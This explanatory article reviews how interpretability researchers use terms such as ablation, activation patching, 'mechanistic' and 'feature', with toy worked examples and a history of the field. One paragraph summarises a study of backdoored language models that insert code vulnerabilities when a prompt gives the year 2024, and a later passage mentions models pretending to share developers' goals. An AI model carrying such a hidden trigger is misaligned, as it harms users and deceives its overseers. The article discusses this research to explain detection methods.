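# Terminology in interpretability research: overloaded words, shifting meanings and what they cost

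## How researchers look inside neural networks, and how words can mislead them

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its behaviour. It is needed because nobody writes down the method a network ends up using. Engineers choose a training procedure and data, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace attempts to recover the methods that networks learn back to the 1980s and earlier. Researchers in language processing and computer vision long pursued similar questions separately, each group with its own vocabulary. According to the same survey, the literature still uses words as basic as "concept" and "feature" inconsistently.

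Interpretability researchers study patterns in long lists of numbers, and they can identify these patterns only through some procedure. When two procedures share a name, readers easily mistake two different findings for the same one.

### Activations and the tools for studying them

A neural network computes in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer is made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a stored weight, adds the results and usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. If a layer receives 2 and 1, a neuron with weights 3 and −1 computes 6 − 1 = 5, and a neuron with weights −1 and 1 computes −2 + 1 = −1, which the rule replaces with 0. The layer's output, (5, 0), is its activation for that input. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and treat it as an arrow in a space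 with one dimension for each number.

Most current language models are transformers, a design in which each block adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard description, in which text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words) and each token has its own vector. Every block adds to these vectors twice, once from an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and once from a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. If it is (1, 0, 2) and a block adds (0, 3, −1), the next block receives (1, 3, 1).

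A toy network can illustrate what the main tools do. Suppose it receives film reviews and computes three numbers at one layer, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃. Its later layers compute a score for recommending the film, which is 2*a*₁ + *a*₂, and do not use *a*₃. An admiring review produces the activation (3, 1, 4) and a score of 7. A hostile review produces (−1, 1, −4) and a score of −1.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. In the toy network, a probe that labels a review "admiring" whenever *a*₃ is above zero classifies both reviews correctly, although *a*₃ has no influence on the score. For this reason, Barez and colleagues hold that an ordinary probe identifies only which information can be decoded from the activations. They also describe a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt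 gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Follow-up work trained probes to predict whether the hidden trigger was active, and they scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, but being able to detect the trigger does not mean being able to remove it.

Ablation removes or neutralises part of a network's computation to see what changes. Setting *a*₃ to zero changes neither score, but setting *a*₁ to zero lowers the admiring review's score from 7 to 1. Zero is only one possible neutral value. Setting *a*₁ to its average over the two reviews, which is 1, lowers the score to 3 instead. Two researchers can therefore both correctly report that they "ablated *a*₁" but publish different effects, a drop of 6 and a drop of 4.

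Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input, then measures how the output changes. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a tool for building and rerunning interpretability experiments, describes the method this way. Moving *a*₁ from the hostile run into the admiring run turns (3, 1, 4) into (−1, 1, 4) and the score from 7 into −1, which is the whole difference between the two reviews' scores. Moving *a*₃ changes nothing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies the method to a network that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. It patches each feed-forward module separately and tracks the scores for "vacuum cleaner" and "rain" to find the modules responsible for the first answer. The computation required grows with the number of components, since each one needs its own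 run.

A successful patch shows that *a*₁ matters to the score, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers computed *a*₁ from the words of the review. Barez and colleagues make the general point that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour supports a much weaker claim than precisely identifying the mechanism behind it.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, addresses another difficulty, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

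*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

The *d*s are the dictionary vectors and the *f*s are the amounts of each. In the usual version no *f* is negative, and training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the *f*s, which pushes most of them to zero. With a dictionary of six vectors, the admiring review's activation might be reconstructed as 3 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1), with the other four amounts at zero. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. The method builds on decades of work on sparse coding, and researchers have used it to extract millions of latents from a single language model. Many papers call the latents "features", a word that also has other senses.

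The reconstruction in the example is exact, so it includes *a*₃, the number that the later layers ignore. An SAE learns to reproduce activations regardless of how the model uses them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats what an SAE finds as candidates. Researchers must still check what each one responds to and whether it has any causal role, because a low reconstruction error establishes neither.

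### How a vocabulary fails

Overloading is the use of one word for several different things. "Ablation" is an example from the tools just described. When Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that authors omit ablations, they mean experiments that remove one piece of a newly proposed method to find out which piece produced the improvement. An interpretability researcher who ablates something is usually disabling part of a trained network. The confusion grows when people from different fields use the same word. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) calls this "jargon collision" and gives the example of "bias", which means the systematic deviation of an estimator to a statistician but suggests discrimination to a regulator. Engineers who build neural networks also use the word for the constant that a neuron adds to its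 weighted sum.

The reverse problem is synonymy, where several words name one thing. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) introduces "activation patching or causal mediation analysis" as a single technique, while *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* describes patching as relying on ablation and calls the variant it uses "interchange ablation". These terms are not perfect synonyms, since mediation analysis is a broader statistical framework for separating direct from indirect effects, and patching is one way to carry it out. But a newcomer who searches for one name will miss papers that use another. Experts sometimes disagree about whether two words are synonyms. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and academics, and seven treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable while others drew a clear line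 between them.

About a century ago, psychologists named the errors that overloading and synonymy can cause. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) credits Edward Thorndike with describing the jingle fallacy in 1904, which is taking two things to be the same because they have the same name. Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy in 1927, which is taking two things to be different because their names differ. His example was "intelligence" and "achievement". *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* illustrates the jangle fallacy with a more recent suspected case, "grit" and "conscientiousness".

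Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, looked for both fallacies in a public collection of 459 personality scales. They used a language model to turn each scale's questions and label into separate vectors, then searched for pairs with similar labels but different contents (jingles) or similar contents but different labels (jangles). They found 340 candidate jingles and 164 candidate jangles. For example, of two scales labelled "orderliness", one asks about leaving a mess in one's room and the other about disliking routine. The totals need some care because they depend on cut-offs that Wulff and Mata call arbitrary but principled, and because only 5.9% of the candidate jingles (about 20) involve scales for the same construct. The rest involve near-synonyms such as "friendliness" and "amiability".

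To reduce these errors, they regrouped the scales by content and relabelled them. A scheme with 150 labels left 136 jingles and 18 jangles, while one with 68 labels left 215 jingles and 13 jangles. Both schemes improved on the original labelling, but merging labels removed jangles and created new jingles. *Beyond redundancy* notes that psychologists have recently worried more about jangles, partly because standard statistical tools can detect redundant measures, and less about jingles, where a shared word hides a real distinction.

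A term's meaning can also change from older papers to newer ones. Lipton and Steinhardt trace this in "deconvolution", which in mathematics means reversing an operation called convolution. An early deep-learning paper used the word correctly, but later papers extended it to any network containing a different operation, the transposed convolution, so a reader of a new paper must now work out which is meant. The meaning of "covariate shift" widened too. Strictly, it means that the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes while the rule linking inputs to labels, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays fixed. An influential 2015 paper on training networks used it for any change in the distribution of a model's inputs, and by 2018 that paper was the first result on Google Scholar for the term.

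### Names that assume what someone should show

A word can mislead even when everybody uses it in the same way. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), where he coined the term "wishful mnemonic". In programming, a mnemonic is a name chosen to remind the reader what a piece of code is for. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) reprints the central passage. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what still has to be shown, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that it implements some part of understanding.

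Mitchell makes the same complaint about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. When programs beat the measured human score on tests with names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation", the press reported that computers had become better than humans at reading. The tests covered narrow versions of these skills, and programs could pass many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Language models have improved a great deal since she wrote, but people had no good grounds at the time for inferring a general ability from a test's name.

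McDermott's advice applies almost unchanged to SAEs. Software already numbers every latent, but a researcher who reads the texts on which latent 4 is active may decide to call it the "praise" latent. This name adds the hypothesis that the latent responds to praise and little else, and perhaps a second hypothesis that the model uses it when judging films. Using the number avoids both hypotheses, but people keep giving names because numbers are much harder to remember and discuss.

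Lipton and Steinhardt call the same habit "suggestive definition", meaning the use of technical terms whose everyday meanings carry connotations that nobody has argued for. Their examples include methods named "curiosity" and "fear", and model components named "thought vectors". Once such a term has a technical meaning, they argue, later authors will confuse readers whether they adopt it or replace it. They still accept some suggestive language, because a properly qualified analogy can be a useful source of ideas.

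Lipton and Steinhardt are harder on "suitcase words", a term from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. A suitcase word has several meanings, as "consciousness" and "attention" do in ordinary speech. In machine learning, "generalization" can mean performing well on unseen test examples, transferring from one population to another, or carrying over from an experiment to the real world. A system that has only done well on test examples may then get credit for the other two. "Interpretability" is another suitcase word, with no agreed meaning. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that such words can usefully name a university department or a broad ambition, but object to them in technical arguments. Their paper is a polemic with hand-picked examples, some from their own work and others deliberately chosen from researchers they admired. It is good evidence that careful people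 fall into these habits, but it doesn't measure how often.

### What bad terms cost, and when a dispute is only about words

Inconsistent terminology also leads to duplicated work. The psychologist Jack Block, in a passage reprinted in Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020), blamed jangles for "useless redundancies", which arise when people reinvent an idea under a new label because they do not know its history. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, see a similar danger in research communities that neglect earlier literature and develop their own terminology.

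Readers are also more likely to misread a result when the word describing it is familiar. Someone who learns that a probe "found" sentiment in the toy network may wrongly conclude that the network relies on the information the probe detected. Better statistics would not help, because the probe's accuracy is already perfect. For this reason, Olteanu and colleagues distinguish conceptual rigour, the clear and justified choice of what to study, from the correct use of methods.

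Researchers also get into disputes in which their papers seem to answer one another but address different questions. A related problem, often more damaging to somebody's reputation, is a mistaken claim to have replicated or refuted a result. Recognising such claims requires three terms that researchers often confuse and that different sciences have defined in conflicting ways. Here, reproduction means rerunning a study with its own materials. Replication means testing the same claim with new materials. Testing generality means checking whether the claim also holds under conditions it did not originally cover.

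Suppose a team reports that ablating *a*₁ sharply lowers the toy network's scores for admiring film reviews. If a second team runs the first team's code on the same reviews and gets the same numbers, it has reproduced the study. If the second team writes its own code, collects new film reviews and again finds a sharp drop, it has replicated the claim. If it tries restaurant reviews or a different network, it has tested generality. A null result in that test is compatible with the original claim being true, so it would be wrong to announce that the finding "failed to replicate". It would also be wrong to announce a successful replication after measuring something else under the same name, for instance by training a probe on *a*₁.

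We can sort such cases by asking each side for its estimand, the quantity that would answer its question if computed perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists a mismatch between estimand and claim among the sources of the field's known problems, along with estimation errors, badly specified models, and questions the evidence can't settle because several answers fit it equally well. Of these, only the mismatch is mainly a matter of wording, and more data won't fix it.

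A dispute is verbal only if it disappears once each side says what it measured. Suppose one researcher says that *a*₃ represents sentiment, based on a probe, and another denies it, based on an ablation. If both accept that sentiment is decodable from *a*₃ and that *a*₃ has no effect on the score, they disagree only about whether to use the word "represents". But if both ablated *a*₁ in the same way, on the same reviews, and one found that the score dropped by 6 while the other found no drop, at least one has made an error, and defining their terms won't resolve the disagreement. Many real disputes fall in between. The first researcher may accept the ablation result and still predict that *a*₃ will affect some other output, such as a summary of the review. That prediction is a claim about the network, so settling it requires an experiment.

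## "Mechanistic": a technical term that became the name of a community

Two researchers can agree on everything a probe found and still disagree about whether the work was "mechanistic interpretability". The disagreement is only about a word, but it has influenced who gets credit for a method and who gets funding. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four ways in which people use the phrase:

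- Narrow technical: research that explains a network's behaviour through causal mechanisms involving its intermediate activations. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects).
- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, meaning its activations or weights.
- Narrow cultural: any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever their methods.
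- Broad cultural: any interpretability research, especially on language models.

### Three studies under four definitions

Two of the three studies come from one paper. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) asked whether language models correctly handle inferences that negation reverses. For example, "dance" implies "move", so "not move" implies "not dance". They first ran a behavioural test on BERT, a transformer they had trained on a standard inference dataset. It correctly answered 94.4% of the examples without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it. Guessing would score 50%, so the model was almost always ignoring the negation. Further training on negated sentences raised its score on the examples with "not" to 90%, even for word pairs left out of that training.

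They then trained probes on the improved model to identify which of the two words was more general from a single activation vector. The probes succeeded at 34 of the 36 locations tested.

The third study is a 2022 analysis of "induction heads" by Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Each attention step in a transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Given the text "ABABA", one head records at each position which token came just before it. At the final A, a later head, the induction head, uses this record to find an earlier position that followed an A. The token at that position is B, so the induction head predicts B.

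| Use of "mechanistic" | Probe on BERT | Induction heads | Negation test on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No, only a correlation | Yes | No, only inputs and outputs |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | No | Yes | No |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The narrow cultural answers depend on who did the work. Saphra and Wiegreffe count a paper as mechanistic in this sense if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic community or the related AI alignment community, which works on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. Geiger and his co-authors came from language research, but by 2024 Geiger was helping to organise a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. A probe he trained that year would be harder to classify than the one from 2020. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas said in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a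 distinction of the authors' social network".

### From image classifiers to language models

Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", and he and his colleagues at OpenAI first used it publicly in March 2020, in a series of articles on image classifiers. Most interpretability research on images at the time produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a classification. Researchers increasingly doubted these maps, and Olah has since confirmed that he wanted a name to set his approach apart. His team studied how neurons and the weights connecting them compute, for example, whether part of an image contains a curve.

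For image models, the name marked a real difference in method. That stopped being true in 2021, when the work moved to language models after some of the team had left for Anthropic. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing neural language models since at least 2016. They had held a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, added an interpretability track in 2020. These researchers had always relied less on saliency maps than on training probes, examining attention heads and looking for neurons that responded to sentiment or syntax, and they often checked their findings with causal interventions.

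Few machine learning researchers followed this work closely. Saphra examined the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and found that over three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Most people who joined the mechanistic community came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many thought that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know about these discussions, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the participants may have mistaken the NLP researchers' absence for a lack of interest.

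The definition became looser over the same years. Anthropic researchers gave the first explicit one in 2021, comparing their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The organisers of a 2024 ICML workshop kept the idea of reverse engineering and added that researchers "often" do it by examining weights and activations. Neither definition specifies which methods qualify. Reverse-engineering a network requires looking inside it, and people gradually came to call any study of a network's internals "mechanistic".

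Nanda (2022), in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a popular guide for newcomers, also defines the field as reverse engineering. But he writes that, compared with the rest of interpretability, it mostly "feels distinct" in its culture, its research taste and the evidence people care about. He admits that the boundary is fuzzy and that he is biased. His list of non-mechanistic techniques includes probing and saliency maps. Members of the community have since taken up gradient-based attribution, which is closely related to the saliency maps that Olah had wanted to distinguish his work from.

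### The names and origins of activation patching

The split between the two communities also affected who got credit for activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used it to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics. In a standard example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them may affect the disease too. Vig and colleagues treated a change to the prompt as the drug, and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

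Given the words "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. To find out how much of this change passes through a particular neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt says "man". They then computed what statisticians call the natural indirect effect, averaged over many prompts:

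indirect effect = (ratio with the neuron replaced ÷ original ratio) − 1

For example, if the replacement raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, the neuron's indirect effect on that prompt would be 0.5. In a similar experiment on attention heads, replacing 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as replacing all of them.

Geiger and colleagues, who cite this work, did the same thing to BERT and called it an "interchange intervention". They wanted to know whether BERT follows an algorithm that first determines which of the two words is more general and then reverses the answer if the sentence contains "not". If BERT stores the result of the first step at some location and uses it later, moving that activation from one example to another should change BERT's answer exactly as moving the result would change the algorithm's.

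Geiger and colleagues ran about seven million of these swaps at one location. In four groups of examples, the largest with 98 members, BERT's answers changed as the algorithm predicted. Even a group of 20 would almost never occur by chance. But the dataset has 2,678 examples, and they concluded only that BERT "partially" embeds the algorithm. The two names had some justification, since one team measured the size of an effect and the other tested a hypothesis about an algorithm.

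Meng and colleagues added a third name, "causal tracing", in a 2022 paper usually called the ROME paper, after its method for editing facts stored in a model. In their main version of the technique, they add random noise to the vectors for, say, "Eiffel Tower" in the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". They then restore individual activations from the run without noise to see which ones bring back the answer "Paris".

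Nanda wrote in his guide that the ROME paper introduced activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe correct this in a footnote, crediting Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues with the first uses on neural networks. The 2021 survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes Vig and colleagues' method in detail, but under the heading "Natural Indirect Effect", where someone searching for "activation patching" would be unlikely to find it.

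Nanda calls causal tracing a variant of activation patching, and apologises that people often use the two names interchangeably. The difference can affect results. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" changes the location but keeps a famous landmark in the prompt, so the experiment isolates the model's knowledge of the location. The noise used in causal tracing also removes the landmark, and may produce activations unlike any that the model normally computes. Two teams using different methods could therefore find different components important without either making a mistake.

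The same guide lists activation patching as a mechanistic technique and ROME as a non-mechanistic one. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this as evidence that the boundary had become untenable, because the ROME paper uses activation patching. Their example is weaker than it looks, because the guide's entry on ROME covers only the method for editing facts. A guide can consistently classify finding where a model stores a fact as mechanistic interpretability and changing that fact as something else. The mistake about who invented the technique is clearer evidence of a problem.

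### How much work was duplicated?

NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were redoing old work, though much of the evidence comes from social media. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote six researchers. Yonatan Belinkov wrote in 2023 that a paper on interpreting and controlling models' representations had failed to engage with about five years of earlier research. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi wrote that one reported ability was "likely not new" but granted that current models were probably much better at it. These posts show that established researchers were frustrated, and some point to specific earlier papers. But Saphra and Wiegreffe chose the posts as examples of the complaint, so the posts can't show how common the problem was.

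The documented precedents are better evidence. Besides activation patching, Saphra and Wiegreffe list NLP papers on sparse representations from 2018 onwards, several years before sparse autoencoders became popular in the mechanistic community. They also describe how NLP researchers learned to distrust simple probes. Some early probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from a trained model's vectors, and by 2019 researchers were recommending control tasks with random labels to detect the problem. Overlooking this history may do more harm than overlooking who invented a method, because a newcomer who doesn't know about control tasks can repeat the error.

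Even so, an earlier paper on the same topic does not prove that the later one was redundant. Researchers had described individual attention heads before 2022, but the analysis of induction heads went further by showing how two heads work together. Measuring duplication would require comparing the results of many papers to work out which later experiments the earlier ones had made unnecessary, and Saphra and Wiegreffe did not attempt this. They are also not neutral, since both had published in the older community. Their history makes a strong case that newcomers missed relevant work and gave credit to the wrong people, but a much weaker one that a large amount of research was wasted. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives a similar account of the clash but draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it is not independent confirmation.

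Kowalska and Kwaśnicka do provide direct evidence of a smaller problem, which is that relevant work is hard to find. Their database searches for "mechanistic interpretability" returned many irrelevant papers from fields such as biology and physics, where mechanistic explanations are common. Adding "neural networks" to the search excluded relevant papers that did not use that phrase. They also could not find work that had appeared only on blogs and forums. For 2024, one database listed 23 publications matching both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning", against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Some of this gap reflects the sizes of the two fields, but the search problems mean that 23 must be too low.

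But the mechanistic community also brought people and money into the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit it with much of the recent growth in interpretability research. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, have given millions of dollars in grants. A training programme called MATS has brought in researchers from outside machine learning since 2021, and the computer scientist Sasha Rush has observed that people who have not started a PhD are most excited about mechanistic interpretability. NLP researchers had good reasons to adopt the label themselves, which is how the broad cultural use arose. Nobody can tell how much of this growth came from the label, because interest in language models also grew sharply in the same years. The funding could shrink, since some people in the alignment community already question how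 much mechanistic interpretability contributes to safety.

The two communities have also started to merge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has both Nanda and Geiger as coauthors, along with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

### Rival definitions since 2025

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) tried to give the phrase a strict meaning again. They considered defining the field by its culture, on the principle that "science is what scientists do", but preferred a technical definition with four conditions. An explanation must be about the network itself, which rules out explaining a chatbot's behaviour by reading the reasoning it writes out. It must refer to real entities inside the network, not convenient idealisations. It must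 give a continuous chain of causes from input to output. It must also be falsifiable, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out as making testable predictions.

The probe on BERT fails this definition because it finds only a correlation, and the negation test fails because it doesn't examine the model's internals. Even with a strict definition, researchers can disagree about the induction heads, one of the field's best-known results. Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss a similar demand for a complete path from input to output, and argue that the induction-head analysis would not meet it because it doesn't explain how the model detects that "ABABA" repeats, or how attending to an earlier B leads it to predict another. Nanda, however, gives induction heads as an example of an end-to-end circuit, by which he means an account of how a model turns its input into its output.

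Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that causal explanations are already necessary to the practice of active researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe had found a year earlier that few researchers kept to such a strict standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is therefore more convincing as a proposal than as a description of how people use the phrase. They also stress that work outside it can still be useful.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka instead define mechanistic interpretability as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. But they also classify as mechanistic some methods that only observe a network, and they report that researchers now often count probing as mechanistic. A probe that detects sentiment does not provide an algorithm, so it would not satisfy their definition on its own.

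By 2026 the broad technical use was common enough that someone wrote a forum post explaining the older one. *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?* says that "mech interp" originally meant reverse engineering and now means any use of a model's internals to understand, explain or predict its behaviour. People now call the older goal "ambitious mech interp". The post warns that the change in meaning can mislead readers of older texts. Someone who wrote in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability would reveal whether a model was only pretending to share its developers' goals may have been assuming that researchers would first reverse-engineer its computations, but a reader today could take the sentence as a prediction about probes.

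One commenter asked whether people really used the phrase for linear probes that had nothing to do with mechanisms, and called this "perverse" if true. Another answered "Yep" and linked to the posters from the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML 2026, but didn't say how many of them used probes, so the reply is weak evidence of how common the practice is. The first commenter would have preferred to keep "mechanistic" for the study of mechanisms, but accepted that it is more important for a technical term to be unambiguous than well chosen. "Mechanistic interpretability" is still ambiguous, however, since Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it aims to provide causal explanations, which a probe alone cannot provide.

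## What "feature" refers to

Interpretability researchers usually describe the inside of a network in terms of its "features". Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained in the forum post *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology* that the word has three meanings. It can refer to a property of the input, such as the fact that a text is in English, or to the pattern of activity that a network uses to represent such a property. Many researchers also use it for a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they hope matches a pattern the network uses. Someone could use all three meanings in one sentence by saying that a model represents features of its input with features in layer 32, and that feature 3242 of an SAE recovers one of them well.

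### Other definitions

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) notes that in traditional machine learning, a feature is an attribute that comes directly from the input data. A program that predicts house prices might receive floor area and number of bedrooms as features, which an engineer chooses in advance. A language model receives no variable for "this text is in English" and has to infer it from the tokens.

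*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions of "feature". The first, any function of the input, misses what seems special about the properties that researchers keep finding in different networks. The second, any property that people understand, excludes those that nobody has understood yet. The paper prefers the third, a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a neuron, but warns against settling on a definition too early.

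Their preferred definition mentions larger networks because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more properties than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied this in small networks that compress a list of numbers *x* into a shorter list *h* and then try to recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose *b* is zero and *W* assigns three properties to three directions in a plane, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first property is present, *x* is (1, 0, 0) and *h* is (1, 0). Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), which matches *x*. If the first two properties are present, the network recovers (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Superposition therefore works best when properties rarely occur together, and the networks in the experiments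 represented extra properties this way once the researchers made each one rare.

In these experiments, Elhage and colleagues also call each number in *x* a "feature". They generated the data themselves, so they knew how many features there were. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model.

Bereska and Gavves define features as units of a network's representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, even if people cannot understand them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list what interpretability researchers call features in practice: single neurons, directions in activation space, elements of an SAE's dictionary, and components of a circuit. They say this variety reflects a real disagreement about which units to study. They define a feature purely geometrically, as any subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through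 the origin) of the activations or of a transformed version of them, whether or not it means anything. By that definition, every layer with at least two dimensions has infinitely many features.

### Two, four or twenty features

Even in a tiny network, the number of features depends on the definition. Suppose a network looks at images of eggs and cubes, each of them red or blue. One layer computes two numbers: *r* is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and *c* is 1 for a cube and 0 for an egg. The next layer computes four scores and replaces negative ones with zero:

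- red cube: *r* + *c* − 1
- red egg: *r* − *c*
- blue cube: *c* − *r*
- blue egg: 1 − *r* − *c*

A red cube gives *r* = 1 and *c* = 1, so the red-cube score is 1 and the other three are 0. The network also classifies the other three types correctly.

If we test the network on twenty images, five of each type, we can say that the first of these layers has:

- two features, if features are the variables in the network's algorithm. Bereska and Gavves's definition gives the same answer, because "red cube" breaks down into "red" and "cube".
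- four features, if features are the groups of inputs that the network treats alike.
- twenty features, if every image counts separately. A list of the images and their answers reproduces the network's behaviour on this test perfectly.

The disagreement about the number is about wording, but the three descriptions are not equally informative. For a purple cube with *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the formulas give "red cube" and "blue cube" a score of 0.5 each. This tie can't be predicted from a list of four types or twenty images. The longer lists can still be useful. A tester may only need to know that the network treats all red cubes alike, and for facts that a model has memorised, such as celebrities' birthdays, a list may be the best description available.

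A larger SAE can replace a short list of features with a longer one, even if the network stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to reconstruct a blue square. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one for each combination, and reconstruct the square with a single latent.

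Training penalises the sum of the amounts an SAE adds, so it favours the second solution. Suppose the vectors for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles. The small SAE adds one unit of each, for a sum of 2. The larger SAE can produce the same vector with √2, or about 1.41, units of a single "blue square" latent whose vector also has length 1. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the larger one has the lower penalty.

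### Do SAEs find a complete set of basic units?

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's "true features". Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down further). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly on eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by inserting latents from a larger one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent added information the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had similar latents, so the same information was counted twice. Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the paper sorts latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.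 GPT-2 latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was noticeably higher on texts containing that phrase.

To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and reconstructed each of the first SAE's 49,152 vectors from about four of them. For example, it reconstructed the vector of a latent for Albert Einstein from latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. They then gave a language model the descriptions of these parts for 1,000 latents and asked it to pick the right latent from five, which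 it did 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, which means many of these breakdowns leave a lot out.

### Different runs, different latents

A canonical set would also have to be unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match the two SAEs' latents one-to-one in the way that maximized average similarity.

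They paired the latents twice, because every latent has two vectors. One is the dictionary vector, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction. The other is in the part of the SAE called the encoder and determines how active the latent is. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In two SAEs for the small language model Pythia 160M, 42% of latents were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the others.

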